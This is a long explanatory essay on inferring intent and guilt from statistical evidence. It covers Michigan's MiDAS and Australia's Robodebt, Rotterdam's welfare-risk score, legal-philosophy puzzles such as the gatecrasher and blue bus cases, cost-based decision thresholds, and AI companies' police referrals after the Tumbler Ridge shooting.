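The discrepancies were often false too. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February. The agency made the same error as Robodebt, but over a shorter period. It spread his earnings evenly over all 13 weeks of the quarter and accused him of earning $723.62 a week while he was unemployed.

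Carmelita Colvin and her employer, a cleaning company, disagreed about why she had stopped working. She said the company had suspended her and never called back, so she assumed she had lost her job. The company reported that she had quit, which would have made her ineligible for benefits. A lawyer who represented her says the agency had programmed the system to accept the employer's account whenever the two sides disagreed. At a hearing in late 2019, the company admitted to relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. Both sides may have believed what they told the agency, so they could have disagreed without either of them lying. By the time a judge dismissed the case in early 2020, a county sheriff's office had refused Colvin a job because of the fraud charge and the debt.

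Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency accused more than 40,000 people. It demanded repayment with a 400% penalty and interest, so someone supposedly overpaid by $2,000 would owe at least $10,000. Some penalties exceeded $187,000. The state's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. The state collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds, and more than a thousand people filed for bankruptcy. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned he had been accused of fraud only when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund.

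The finding that 93% of the charges were wrong comes from a partial audit. There were about 60,000 fraud charges in the period, and Undark reports that the agency reviewed some 22,000 that MiDAS had made automatically. The agency also reviewed a separate set in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. If 44% of all the remaining charges were wrong, the overall rate would be about 62%, close to the two-thirds that the agency later said it had reversed. The audit counted a charge as wrong if there was no fraud, so some of the people wrongly charged may still have been overpaid by mistake. The audit doesn't show how many fraudsters the system missed.

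The lawsuits lasted more than a decade. In a 2017 settlement, the agency promised not to make automated fraud findings without human review, which it said it had stopped doing in 2015. According to Gilman, a class action against the agency ended in 2024 with a $20 million settlement, and two contractors paid a total of $180,000 in another case. Another $55 million settlement for people who had to repay benefits before their appeals ended was awaiting approval in April 2025.

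### Intent in online speech

Online platforms often make intent part of their rules. Instagram may allow people to share hate speech to challenge it, but asks them to make that purpose clear. TikTok's definition of hate speech covers content that "intends to or does" attack a protected group, so a moderator could apply it without deciding what the user intended. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) compares rules like these with research on automated detection.

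Detection models learn from posts that people have labelled by hand. Of 42 papers that introduced collections of labelled posts, 20 mentioned intent in the instructions to labellers, and 15 described giving labellers context, such as the rest of the conversation or the author's profile. Only three did both and also asked whom the post targeted. A label of "hate speech" may therefore record only a stranger's reaction to an isolated sentence. The models also had little context. Of 168 papers on detection, 16 used data about the user and two took the platform's rules into account. ToxicBERT, a widely known model, classifies a joke about killing a housemate over the dishes as a threat.

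The survey ends in early 2024, and newer language models can read a whole conversation along with the platform's rules. In a small test by Wang and colleagues, adding context changed how even GPT-3.5, an old model, classified some statements. They warn that labellers who see more context may interpret it differently and agree less often. They also suggest that platforms ask users their purpose before they post. The question could make an honest user reconsider and leave useful evidence, but the answer alone would show little, because a user who means harm can give the same innocent answer.

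### Language models that label intent

Some researchers use language models to infer intent directly from behaviour. *L2IR* (Guo, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify fraudulent reviewers on Amazon and Yelp, who may disguise themselves by behaving mostly like honest ones. The data cover about 12,000 users of each site, with 821 on Amazon and 1,442 on Yelp already labelled as fraudsters.

A language model first reads each user's reviews next to those of two labelled fraudsters and two labelled honest users with similar histories, and writes a profile of the user's intent. A graph neural network, a program that learns from links between users and from data about each user, then gives everyone a risk score. The language model writes reports on the purpose of up to 4,000 links that join a high-risk user to a low-risk one. Another program turns the profiles and reports into numbers, which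 the final fraud detector uses along with the original data.

The method improves detection. Guo and colleagues removed half of the fraud labels and added L2IR to nine existing detectors. They scored how well each detector found fraudsters without flagging honest users, with 100 as a perfect score. On the Yelp data, the score of one detector, RGTAN, rose from 65.45 to 73.72. The average gain with the same language model was about 5.5 points on Yelp and 2.6 on Amazon.

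It is much less clear that the language model detected anyone's intent. The labels record whether somebody counted as a fraudster and give no independent information about what any user was trying to do. Some of the links may have no purpose. In the Amazon data, two strangers are linked if they gave products the same star rating within a week, so a report on the "intent" behind such a link may explain a coincidence. Scores fell when Guo and colleagues removed the intent profiles or the link reports, but this also removed the language model's summary of the reviews, which could have caused the improvement without any inference about intent. A comparison with plain summaries that did not mention intent would help settle this.

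Scoring a model on its agreement with past labels can also reward it for repeating past mistakes. A model that reproduced the 22,000 automated Michigan findings perfectly would score 100% against those labels and be wrong about fraud in 93% of cases. Even far more accurate labels could contain no information about intent. To test whether a model can infer intent, evaluators need cases where someone established it by other means, preferably in pairs where the behaviour is the same. Mr M and Mr T would make a good pair. A model that saw only their bank entries should not give a confident answer about either of them, and training can teach a model to withhold such answers.

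A post's topic can also mislead language models used for moderation. They sometimes classify harmless comments as toxic because they associate the topic with toxicity, even when the comments contain no offensive words. GPT-4 Turbo, now a fairly old model, made fewer of these errors overall than weaker models did, but its remaining errors were more strongly linked to particular topics. Adding a short introduction that changed the apparent topic also changed how often models misclassified harmless comments. A moderator who relied on such a model could attribute malice to people because of what they talk about. A better model may still have this problem even if it makes fewer errors in total.

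### How courts infer intent

Inferences about intent can be sound even though nobody can observe another person's state of mind. Courts convict people every day on circumstantial evidence of what they intended. Whether a judge or an AI system makes the inference, it depends on finding evidence that would be unlikely if the innocent account were true.

The Royal Commission made an inference of this kind about the officials behind Robodebt. In late 2014 government lawyers had warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. The Commission concluded that nobody closely involved could credibly have believed the department had dropped averaging in the meantime. The proposal still included the same number of reviews, 866,857, and the expected savings had barely changed, from A$1.2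 billion to A$1.1 billion. Abandoning the method should have changed those figures a great deal.

Establishing what particular officials had intended took much more work. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the agency's report, describes how investigators studied thousands of documents, heard from more than 40 witnesses and questioned all six. They found that two officials had intentionally misled others, one while preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other during an inquiry by the government's ombudsman. They found no corrupt conduct by the other four. They used the balance of probabilities, a standard that Australian law applies more strictly to grave accusations. The agency did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal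 trial and the remaining evidence couldn't prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

An automated system usually has only the data that somebody has already collected. A court can call witnesses and question them, which is how the hearing in Colvin's case revealed that the employer was relying on hearsay. A court also considers a specific accusation against one person, who can offer an explanation that nobody else had thought of. This reduces the risk of leaving out a possible explanation, the error that inflated the probability of fraud in the earlier table. The accuser also has to prove the case, so if the evidence fits guilt and innocence about equally well, the accused should win. Robodebt and MiDAS reversed this burden of proof by treating silence as a reason to find against the person.

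Human investigators make mistakes too. The ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 and concluded that its rules reflected the law, after officials had misled his office. Hearings are also slow, and no agency could hold 866,857 of them. But an agency can correct people's payments without deciding what they intended. It can reclaim the overpayments that payslips prove, without alleging fraud, and keep its investigators for cases where something other than the discrepancy suggests deceit.

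## Using group statistics against an individual

In the earlier benefits example, the starting probability of fraud came from statistics about other claimants. Few people object to using a statistic as a starting point. People disagree much more about whether a statistic alone can ever justify a finding against someone, even if it makes guilt very likely.

### The gatecrasher

In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who climbed over the fence. They sue one spectator, A, for the price of admission. The probability that A did not pay is 50.1%, and civil courts ordinarily find for the side more likely to be right. Yet it seems plainly unjust for A to lose. The organisers could use the same argument against every spectator and collect 1,000 admission fees, although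 499 people had already paid.

The problem would remain even if the margin were wider. If only 10 people had paid, A would be 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, but the organisers would still know nothing about him except that he was there. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, discusses a criminal version in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard. The hundredth knew nothing of the plan, and no evidence shows which prisoner he was. Most philosophers who discuss the case think a court should not convict a prisoner picked at random, even though he is 99% likely to be guilty. Raising the threshold to 99.9% wouldn't help, because the same problem would arise in a yard with 10,000 prisoners and one innocent man.

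Courts normally refuse to rely on group statistics alone, though they accept other evidence that is no stronger. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a case in which a bus causes harm. If a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, a court can find against the company. If there is no witness and the only evidence is that the company runs 70% of the buses in the area, a court would normally refuse to do so. The probability that the company owned the bus is about the same in both cases, provided that, before the witness spoke, the bus was as likely to be the company's as not.

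Cohen blamed the mathematics of probability. The probabilities of the two sides must add up to 100%, so a court that follows them must count weakness in one side's case as strength in the other's. But both sides can have a weak case. At the rodeo, neither has any evidence about what A did, and a court can't tell that from the figure of 50.1%.

### Cause, sensitivity and normal explanation

Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, uses causation to explain what statistical evidence lacks. In her example, Mrs Smith breaks both legs after swerving to avoid a cab in a town with two cab companies, where Red Cab runs six of every ten cabs. Thomson holds that a verdict against Red Cab should not be right merely by luck, and that evidence rules out luck only if it has a suitable causal connection with the act. A witness's memory has that connection if the sight of a red cab produced it.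 Red Cab's market share has no such connection with this accident, so a verdict based on it would be unjust even if it happened to be true.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare challenge the idea that a change in market share should affect whether the evidence counts as causal. The difficulty is greatest at 100%. If Red Cab ran every cab in town, Mrs Smith should obviously win, but its market share would be no more causally connected with the accident than before. Thomson could answer that a share of 100% leaves no room for luck. But then the absence of luck matters more than causation, and it is hard to see why a share of 99.999% would leave too much room for luck.

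Enoch and colleagues propose *sensitivity* instead. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. They argue that knowledge requires sensitivity, and that beliefs based on bare statistics lack it. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still have run 70% of the buses. They also give a practical reason for courts to care. If spectators lost their cases because of the head count, A would face the same verdict whether or not he paid, so the law would give him no reason to pay.

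Good evidence can fail this test. Suppose a burglar leaves his fingerprints on a safe, and a corrupt officer had planned to plant the same prints if she found none. The real prints are excellent evidence, even though prints would still have been there if he had been innocent. A different problem is that the evidence is sensitive with Cohen's original numbers, but only because they are so close to the threshold. If A had paid, 500 of the 1,000 would have paid, the probability that he had not paid would have been exactly 50%, and the organisers would have lost.

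The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a condition called safety, which requires that the finding could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend sensitivity against him and question the value of safety. They are also sceptical that theories of knowledge should determine legal policy. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* says that the 2012 paper began to explain people's intuitions about statistics but did not treat that explanation as a justification for the law.

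The philosopher Martin Smith offers a third account, *normic support*. Evidence gives normic support to a claim if, given that evidence, the claim being false would need more explanation than the claim being true. Smith thinks a finding against someone needs such support. If a witness says that the bus was blue and it wasn't, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or a lie. But if A turns out to have paid, nothing needs explaining, because some of the spectators did pay, even if only 10 did.

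DNA evidence is the hardest case for this theory. An innocent person can share a DNA profile with the offender by coincidence, which needs no more explanation than a lottery win. The theory therefore seems to forbid a conviction based on a match alone, however rare the profile. According to Ross, some writers who otherwise reject bare statistical evidence make an exception for DNA evidence with less than a 1 in 10 million chance of error.

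### The case for relying on statistics

Some philosophers and lawyers think courts should accept the statistics because they think all evidence is ultimately statistical. On this view, a court trusts the witness to the bus accident because people in similar conditions usually identify buses correctly, so the 70% figure for her testimony is also a fact about a group. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, argues that evidence can be enough for a verdict without giving the court knowledge.

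Refusing to use accurate statistics also produces errors. Suppose the Blue Bus Company causes 80 of 100 accidents in which nobody can identify the bus. A court that always found against the company would be right 80 times, while one that always refused to would leave 80 victims without compensation from the company that injured them. Ross draws on lawsuits over drugs and industrial negligence to argue that such refusals can be a serious injustice to the injured person. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which Schauer mentions, California's Supreme Court allowed liability based on each drug maker's share of the market, so that each company could pay roughly for the harm it had caused overall. This solution is much less useful for accusations against individuals, because a fraud conviction can't be divided in proportion to the probability of guilt.

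Schauer has defended statistical verdicts, but he thinks the rodeo is a poor example. Courts try people for particular acts, and the rodeo had 501 fraudulent entries. The chance that A committed any given one is only 1 in 1,000. One could object that the organisers only want A's unpaid admission fee, so it shouldn't matter when he climbed the fence. Schauer accepts that his solution doesn't work for the bus, where everyone knows which accident the case is about.

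Even someone willing to rely on statistics has to decide which ones to use. Suppose A is over sixty and sits beside the fence. If 90 of the 100 spectators over sixty paid but 45 of the 50 people beside the fence did not, the first group suggests that he probably paid and the second that he probably didn't. Choosing between such groups is called the *reference class problem*. A narrower group, such as people over sixty beside the fence, resembles A more closely but provides less data, and A may be its only member. A witness also belongs to many groups, some more reliable than others, but a court can at least question her about what she saw.

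### Do higher stakes require more evidence?

Another possible explanation is that accusations need unusually good evidence because mistakes are so harmful. Defenders of *moral encroachment*, including the philosophers Rima Basu, Renée Jorgensen Bolinger and Sarah Moss, apply this idea to belief. They argue that how strong the evidence must be to justify a belief depends partly on how morally bad it would be to be wrong. Believing that somebody is a thief therefore requires more evidence than believing that they take sugar in their coffee, even if both are equally probable.

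Basu, Bolinger and Moss disagree about what is morally bad about judging an individual by group statistics. Basu holds that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. Bolinger stresses that when many people rely on the same racial generalisation, the mistakes repeatedly fall on the same people. Moss argues that we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that someone may be an exception to a statistic, a possibility the statistic can't rule out.

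High stakes alone don't solve the rodeo puzzle. A would lose the same amount of money whether the court relied on the head count or on a witness, yet only the head count seems unacceptable. Moss's version explains the difference better, because a witness who saw A climb the fence gives the court a reason to think he isn't an exception.

Evidentialists, who think that only evidence can justify a belief, reply that an accusation is no less likely to be true because it would be hurtful if false. On this view, an official may reasonably think it 90% likely that a woman hid her wages and still be wrong to stop her benefit, because morality limits how the official may act on that belief. The stakes can also be high on both sides, as when doubting a woman who reports an assault may wrong her but believing her may wrong the man she accuses.

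For systems that produce probabilities, the evidentialist approach is more practical. A program that lowered its figures to spare people would lose its calibration, and officials couldn't tell how strong the evidence was. It is better to report 90% and account for the harm of mistakes when setting the threshold for acting. Moral encroachment matters more if a language model writes that someone "committed fraud", since that sentence leaves out the 10% chance that they didn't.

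### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for the risk that they were breaking the rules. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data, some of which the city had disclosed by accident. The model combined 315 inputs, including age, gender and Dutch language ability, into a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year.

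The model learned from 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The training labels didn't distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud, so the model couldn't learn the difference. It also used caseworkers' comments, but only as a 1 for a comment and a 0 for none, so praise for someone's motivation had the same effect as criticism.

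About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of a random sample of recipients. If the two groups differed in no other way, a score of 0.5 would mean a 21% probability that the person had broken a rule, and a score of 0.7 would mean about 38%. Adjusting for this wouldn't change anyone's rank, but an official who took 0.7 to mean 70% would greatly overestimate the probability.

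The groups probably did differ in other ways, because the city had chosen people through tips and themed checks as well as at random. If it had mostly investigated women after tips and men at random, women could look more dishonest than men in the data even if they weren't. The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet being young raised scores more than any other trait.

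The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If random checks catch 21 rule-breakers in every 100 people, the model would catch about 32, and the other 68 people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed a chart of the model's performance, called it "essentially random guessing". The model was weak, but her description seems too harsh if the city's figure is right.

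The reporters tested individual traits by changing one at a time in copies of the data. For example, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in another, then compared the scores. The table lists some of their results and adds whether each input would have been the same if the person had broken no rule.

| Input | Effect when the reporters changed it | Same if the person were innocent? |
|---|---|---|
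| Age | The average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559 | Yes |
| Gender | Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be high-risk | Yes |
| Dutch language ability | People with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely as fluent speakers to be high-risk | Yes |
| Having one child | The high-risk share was 1.09 times its usual size | Yes |

The combined effect could be large. A typical 30-year-old man ranked at 16,815, and anyone above 27,000 risked an investigation. Changing his profile to that of a single mother of two who had recently left a long relationship and was struggling with bills raised the ranking to about 28,700, even though none of the changes involved hiding anything from the city.

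Most of these inputs would have been the same if such a woman had reported everything correctly, so the score does badly on sensitivity. It also fails Thomson's test, since breaking a benefit rule doesn't change anyone's age or native language, and nobody showed that those traits cause fraud. It lacks normic support too, because a high scorer's innocence would need no special explanation. Most high scorers were probably innocent. The score also gave her no specific allegation to deny.

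Some inputs could depend on conduct but still mislead. People with roommates received higher scores, so if the city relied on self-reports, an honest person who reported a roommate would look riskier than a cheat who hid one.

The tests can't show whether the model was wrong about these groups. People with poor Dutch may have broken reporting rules more often, perhaps because they misunderstood them. The city refused to release the results of past investigations, which the reporters needed to check this. But it accepted their overall findings of bias and concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

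### Using scores only to choose whom to check

Rotterdam used its score to choose people for investigation, not to establish that anyone had cheated. Investigators could then look at evidence about the individual, such as bank statements. A city that can't check all 30,000 people has to choose somehow, and a weak statistic may be good enough for that. Rotterdam also argued that early checks help people, because an unreported change becomes more unpleasant for them the longer it goes unnoticed.

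Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) rejects this defence. It argues that looking for past fraud is still profiling if the suspicion comes from traits a person shares with others. It doesn't count a mismatch between the earnings reported by a worker and by their employer as profiling, because the mismatch concerns that worker's own case. Amnesty considers selection itself a harm, because the state treats the person as a suspect. In Rotterdam, investigators went through one mother's laundry and counted toothbrushes. Hundreds of people with high scores lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

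Amnesty also warns of a feedback loop. If officials check one group more often, they will find more violations in it, and the next model trained on those results may rate the group as riskier. Amnesty wants governments to ban such profiling in social security, policing and migration, even if a human makes the final decision.

The best evidence against a complete ban comes from Amnesty's own example of Dutch student grants. Checks based on a risk profile found incorrect or fraudulent claims 28% to 39% of the time, compared with 3.6% to 3.8% for random checks. Amnesty objects that more than 60% of the students selected by the profile had done nothing wrong, but the same was true of more than 96% of those selected at random. To find 100 bad claims, officials would have to check no more than about 260 innocent students using the profile, compared with at least 2,500 using random selection.

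Those totals don't show which innocent students are checked. The profile used age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that supports responsible profiling, found no statistical support for the first two. Distance helped predict misuse, but it was strongly correlated with having a migrant background, so Algorithm Audit judged it inappropriate too. Random checks inconvenience more innocent people but give everyone the same chance of selection. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism recommended replacing data-driven profiling with random checks.

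Amnesty demands that officials treat correlations as spurious until they have established a cause. That is reasonable for findings against individuals but seems too strict for choosing whom to check. If a correlation keeps appearing in new random samples, using it can spare many innocent people a check, whatever its cause. Amnesty replies that random samples still reflect discrimination in society. That is a good reason to exclude traits such as language and gender, but a weaker reason to ignore a discrepancy in someone's own file.

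A weak score may justify a letter asking for a bank statement, but it is a poor reason to search someone's home. People should also be able to find out why officials chose to check them. The Pulitzer Center reports that government-backed auditors in Rotterdam found people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. An agency that uses scores should also keep checking some people at random. Rotterdam did, which made it possible to measure how much its training data exaggerated rule-breaking.

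## Setting the threshold when errors have unequal costs

An organisation needs stronger evidence before taking a step that would do more harm to an innocent person. It can use a short formula to calculate the threshold from the harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an official must decide whether to act against someone who did the thing in question with probability *p*. C_FP is the cost of a false positive, the harm that acting does to an innocent person. C_FN is the cost of a false negative, the harm that acting would have prevented if the person is guilty. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and not acting is a mistake with probability *p*, so the average costs are:

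cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × C_FP

cost of not acting = *p* × C_FN

Acting is better when it costs less on average, which happens when *p* × C_FN is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

act if *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the usual standard of proof in civil courts. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Benjamin Franklin's ratio was a hundred to one, which gives a threshold of about 99%.

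Blackstone's ratio compares how bad the errors are, not how often they happen. A court with a 91% threshold won't necessarily free ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts. If the evidence is nearly always conclusive, the court will make few errors of either kind.

The formula also requires calibrated probabilities. In Rotterdam, a score of 0.7 may have corresponded to a probability of about 38%, so anyone who applied a 60% threshold to the raw scores would have acted against people who were probably innocent.

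### A threshold for each step

The costs of errors depend on what the official is about to do, so an agency that uses one threshold for every decision will be too harsh, too lenient or both. The table gives invented costs for a benefits agency.

| Step | Harm if the person is innocent | Loss prevented if the person is guilty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for a payslip | $20 | $400 | 5% |
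| Pausing payments | $600 | $400 | 60% |
| Financial penalty | $5,000 | $500 | 91% |
| Report to the police | $20,000 | $1,000 | 95% |

In the earlier example, a discrepancy over wages made it 20% likely that a woman had committed fraud. On these figures, the agency should write to her and do nothing else yet. Her reply may raise or lower that probability, which would improve the next decision. The table doesn't count this benefit, so the true threshold for sending a letter is below 5%.

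Courts also require more certainty when more is at stake. The Conversation's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* contrasts courts' formal standards of proof with the way people treat an AI system's probabilities as certainties. Facial recognition software wrongly connected Angela Lipps of Tennessee to frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Police arrested her at gunpoint, and she spent five months in jail. The match could have justified checking where she was when the frauds took place.

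Steps that seem minor in a single case can do a lot of harm when applied to many. Before California began scoring claims, its employment department sent about 40% of applications to staff to check manually, mostly for identity problems. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, staff could process about 2,000 claims a day early in the pandemic, but in the summer of 2020 the department was sending them 24,000 a day. The backlog reached 1.7 million claims, with delays of at least three weeks and often several months. Since the checks found one fraudulent claim for every 500 flagged, they made sense only if missing one fraud was worse than delaying 499 honest people.

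### When wrongdoing is rare

Suppose a program examines one million people, of whom 5,000 (0.5%) are guilty. It flags 90% of the guilty and 2% of the innocent, which comes to 4,500 guilty people and 19,900 innocent ones. About 82% of the people it flags are therefore innocent. This happens because innocent people outnumber guilty ones by 199 to 1, so 2% of the innocent is more people than 90% of the guilty.

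A stricter setting might catch 60% of the guilty and flag 0.1% of the innocent.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people flagged | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Guilty people missed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Innocent people flagged | 19,900 | 995 |
| Share of flagged people who are innocent | 82% | 25% |

Moving from the strict setting to the lenient one catches 1,500 more guilty people and flags 18,905 more innocent ones. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 12.6 times as bad as a false positive. Under the costs in the first table, a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive when the only consequence is a letter, but less bad when the consequence is a paused payment. The agency could therefore write to everyone above the lenient cutoff and consider pausing payments only for people above the strict one.

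The formula applies to each person's own probability of guilt, so a high average across a group doesn't justify acting against everyone in it. Under the lenient setting, flagged people are 18% likely to be guilty on average, but those whom the strict setting would not have flagged are only 7% likely to be.

### California's stopped claims

Pondera, a contractor owned by Thomson Reuters, scored California's unemployment claims. Its software, which Eubanks identifies as FraudCaster, flagged the 1.1 million claims on which the state stopped payment. At least 600,000 were legitimate, so the false discovery rate was at least 600,000 ÷ 1,100,000, or about 55%.

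The 55% figure is a minimum because it counts only the 600,000 people who passed the identity check. The other 500,000 include any honest claimants who gave up or had no reason to log in. If a fifth of them were honest, the rate would be 64%. However, an identity check can't expose someone who claims in their own name while hiding a job, so the 55% depends on the Legislative Analyst's Office being right that the 600,000 claims were legitimate.

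In a statement on the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* page, the department gave a larger count, reporting that additional criteria had flagged 1.4 million claimants as high-risk. Dividing by that count would give a minimum of 43%, but the count may include people whose payments continued.

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) reported that more than 600,000 people with legitimate claims got their accounts unfrozen, but only after weeks of missed payments. The department had made a similar mistake that September, when it told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards. It had no plan for unfreezing the cards of legitimate claimants, according to a report published by the California State Assembly.

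The same report estimates that the department paid $810 million on fraudulent claims in prisoners' names, and the state suspected $18.7 billion of fraud in the federal programme for self-employed workers. At most 500,000 of the stopped claims were fraudulent, so stopping them all was better than doing nothing only if missing a fraudulent claim was at least 1.2 times as bad as stopping an honest one. That ratio isn't absurd, since a fraudulent claim could cost thousands of dollars.

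The department could also have asked everyone it flagged to confirm their identity by a deadline, then stopped payment to those who didn't. Some thieves would have collected another payment or two, but most honest claimants would have kept their income. An official with several options should compare the average cost of each, because the formula compares only two at a time.

Changing the rules can also reduce fraud without judging anyone. The federal programme let self-employed people claim for earlier weeks, which made first payments large and attracted thieves. California stopped backdating claims automatically in September 2020, three months before it hired Pondera, and fraudulent claims fell sharply.

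### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Missing a case of benefit fraud usually costs money, but in other settings a missed case can lead to deaths. In June 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, banned an account for breaking its usage policy and didn't tell the police. In February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

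In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether to refer it to the police. The threshold for a referral was "credible and imminent planning", and the reviewers had not identified any from what they could see at the time. OpenAI's earlier public wording, quoted by Futurism, was similar and allowed a referral for "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

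This threshold required a particular kind of evidence and did not specify a probability. Someone can be quite likely to attack without telling a chatbot whom they will attack, how, or when. The word "imminent" is also a problem. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so even a real plan might not have seemed imminent in June.

O'Leary described several changes, some of which OpenAI had begun before the shooting. A conversation no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer it, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria if it were discovered today. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, periodically review the thresholds in its automated detection, and try harder to find banned users who return. The attacker had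 used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name.

Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), reviewers can dismiss a flag, ban the user, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. Users can appeal a ban. The company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the risk must still be imminent. In October the company added milder steps, described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this keeps happening.

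Milder steps can have lower thresholds because they do less harm to innocent users, but they may also prevent less harm. The ban in June 2025 didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT or alert anyone who could have intervened in person.

### Police referrals since the shooting

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. It hasn't published how they turned out, and its first report on the subject is due in early 2027. Until then, the only evidence about mistakes comes from individual cases.

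A financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he planned to wait for his former girlfriend outside her gym and shoot her if she refused to take him back. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the chats to the local sheriff. Before arresting him, detectives compared the chats with text messages he had sent her, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, though the judge withheld a formal conviction. His lawyer said he had never owned the guns he described, according to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026).

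Referrals by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have had less certain results. One user said in August that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that he sent the messages on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and by early September nobody had charged him. If he had been serious, the delay might have made the report useless. Common Dreams adds that Anthropic didn't give the police the chats, so they couldn't judge for themselves how serious he was.

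In September, Anthropic reported a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office, and then that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. She said she uses AI like a diary (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reports that another referral sent police to a man's home in South Korea, where they found no dangerous materials.

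Errors in these cases are hard to count. We know what each person typed, but whether they would have attacked anyone is a prediction that nobody can check once the police intervene. A threat may have been serious even if the police found no weapon, and a guilty plea doesn't prove that they prevented a murder, since writing a threat can itself be a crime. An honest tally would separately count people who made criminal threats, people who were preparing an attack, and people who had done neither.

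A lower threshold for reporting can also cause misses. Huxiu warns that people who fear a report may stop talking about violent thoughts, so nobody notices they need help. Futurism warns that users could pretend to be someone else and type threats to send the police to that person's home. This is easier to do when a company reports more readily.

### Hindsight and single cases

British Columbia is suing OpenAI over the shooting. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the tragedy. That may be true, but the reviewers read the messages without knowing what would follow, unlike anyone who reads them now.

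*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was easier to foresee than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a historical conflict. Those who were told how it ended rated that ending as more probable than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

The shooting makes it easy to overlook the harmless accounts that resembled the attacker's. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts with equally alarming messages in a year, and five of the users later attack someone. Each user has a 0.05% chance of being an attacker. If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken police report, the threshold for reporting is about 0.1%, so the company should report none of them. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.01%, so the company should report all 10,000,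 including 9,995 people who would never have attacked anyone.

If only 50 accounts had looked this alarming, including those of the same five users, the probability would be 10% and reporting would be right under either ratio. We can't tell from a single attack whether the true number is 50 or 10,000, so we can't use it to set the threshold. C_FN, the cost of a miss, also depends on how often a report would stop the attack. If the police could prevent only one in four reported attacks, C_FN would be a quarter of the harm of an attack.

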